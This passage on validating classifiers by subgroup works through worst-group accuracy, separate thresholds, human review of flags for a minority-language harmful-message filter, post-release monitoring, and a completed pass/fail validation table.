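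The clusters are less trustworthy for deciding whether a model passes. On the bird data, the ordinary model's accuracy was 76.8% in its worst cluster but 63.3% in the worst true subgroup. If the floor were 75%, testing on the clusters would have passed a model that was below the floor in a true subgroup. The clusters also mixed different subgroups together. The cluster that best matched blond men contained most of them, but only about 14% of its members were blond men.

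In Yang and colleagues' tests without any group labels, the benefit of retraining depended on the cause of the failure. On one set of chest X-rays with imbalanced classes, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 41.7%. Retraining only the network's last layer on balanced data raised it to 75.8%. On another set, where the main problem was that some patient groups were rare, ordinary training reached 68.6% and the best alternative reached 68.7%. No method reliably improved results on kinds of cases missing from the training data. For online comments, the best method gained about five points, but another lost 35 points.

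### Thresholds, restrictions and human review

Retraining takes time, so the developer has to decide what to do in the meantime. Lowering the threshold for the failing group is quick, but the system has to recognise the group when a message arrives. That may be easy if the group is defined by language and impossible if it is defined by a property such as sarcasm. Sohoni and colleagues argue for separate thresholds on skin lesions, because a threshold based on pooled data would give much lower sensitivity than intended on lesions that need a biopsy to diagnose, but they didn't measure how well separate thresholds would work.

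Suppose that in the minority language a lower threshold would catch 80 of the 100 harmful messages but flag 270 of the 900 harmless ones. The table compares some possible arrangements, optimistically assuming that human reviewers make no mistakes.

| Arrangement in the minority language | Harmful messages stopped | Harmless messages blocked | Messages people read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop using the classifier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
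| Current threshold, automatic blocking | 40 | 90 | 0 |
| Current threshold, people check the flags | 40 | 0 | 130 |
| Lower threshold, automatic blocking | 80 | 270 | 0 |
| Lower threshold, people check the flags | 80 | 0 | 350 |
| People read everything | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |

Having people check only the current flags would protect harmless messages but find none of the 60 harmful ones that the classifier misses. To find those, reviewers would have to read the 870 unflagged messages, or between 14 and 15 for each harmful one. Lowering the threshold is more efficient, because reviewers read 220 more messages and find 40 more harmful ones. The cost is still considerable on a large platform, as Tonneau and colleagues' estimates for Twitter showed.

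Restricting the classifier's use is sensible when another safeguard exists. A hospital could stop using a program for one kind of scan and have radiologists read those scans instead. But a platform that switches off its only filter in one language leaves speakers of that language with no protection, which may be worse than a bad filter. Developers of an agent could likewise require a person to approve risky actions when the agent's guard has failed the test in the user's language.

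### What to monitor after release

Each group's share of traffic and its flag rate are easy to track because they need no new reference labels. A sudden change in either is a reason to investigate, though it could come from a new attack, a news event or a software change.

The classifier's catches understate the minority language's share of harmful messages. In the example, that language accounts for 10% of the harmful messages but only 40 of the 895 that the classifier catches, or 4.5%. Suppose the developer has kept classifier A for its higher average and plans to switch to B if the minority language's share of harmful messages reaches 27%. At that point the language would still account for only about 14% of the catches, so a developer who waited for it to reach 27% of the catches would switch far too late.

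To measure sensitivity, reviewers have to label a random sample of each group's messages, including unflagged ones. A sample of 200 minority-language messages would contain only about 20 harmful ones, so the developer may need to combine several weeks' samples. If harm were rarer, the sample would have to be larger. For a reward model, people should rate responses from the newly trained language model, because the responses in the original test no longer represent those the reward model is scoring.

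The developer should also repeat the full test whenever the proxy, its threshold or the system around it changes, and search for new slices among recent errors. It helps to decide in advance what result will trigger human review or withdrawal, because this is harder once people depend on the system.

### A completed validation table

The developer in the example uses one threshold to block messages in both languages, so the relevant measures are sensitivity and the false-positive rate in each language. Before the test, the developer set two pass marks for every group. The lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity must be at least 75%, and the upper end of the 95% interval for the false-positive rate must be at most 5%. An error audit also suggested a problem with messages that switch language halfway through, so the developer collected 200 new ones as a separate sample.

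| | All messages | Majority language | Minority language | Messages that switch language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 895 of 1,000 | 855 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 15 of 20 |
| Interval for sensitivity | 87–91% | 93–96% | 31–50% | 53–89% |
| Harmless messages flagged | 252 of 9,000 | 162 of 8,100 | 90 of 900 | 9 of 180 |
| Interval for false-positive rate | 2.5–3.2% | 1.7–2.3% | 8.2–12.1% | 2.7–9.2% |
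| Fluent reviewers' recheck of labels | – | No problem found | No problem found | Not yet done |
| Result | Not a criterion | Pass | Fail | Undecided |
| Action now | – | Block automatically | Lower the threshold; people check the flags | People check the flags |
| Next step | – | Sample regularly | Collect messages, retrain, test on new ones | Recheck labels, collect more messages |
| Watch after release | Mix of languages | Sensitivity and false alarms | Share of harmful messages, reviewers' workload | Number of such messages |

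The figures for all messages would have met both pass marks.
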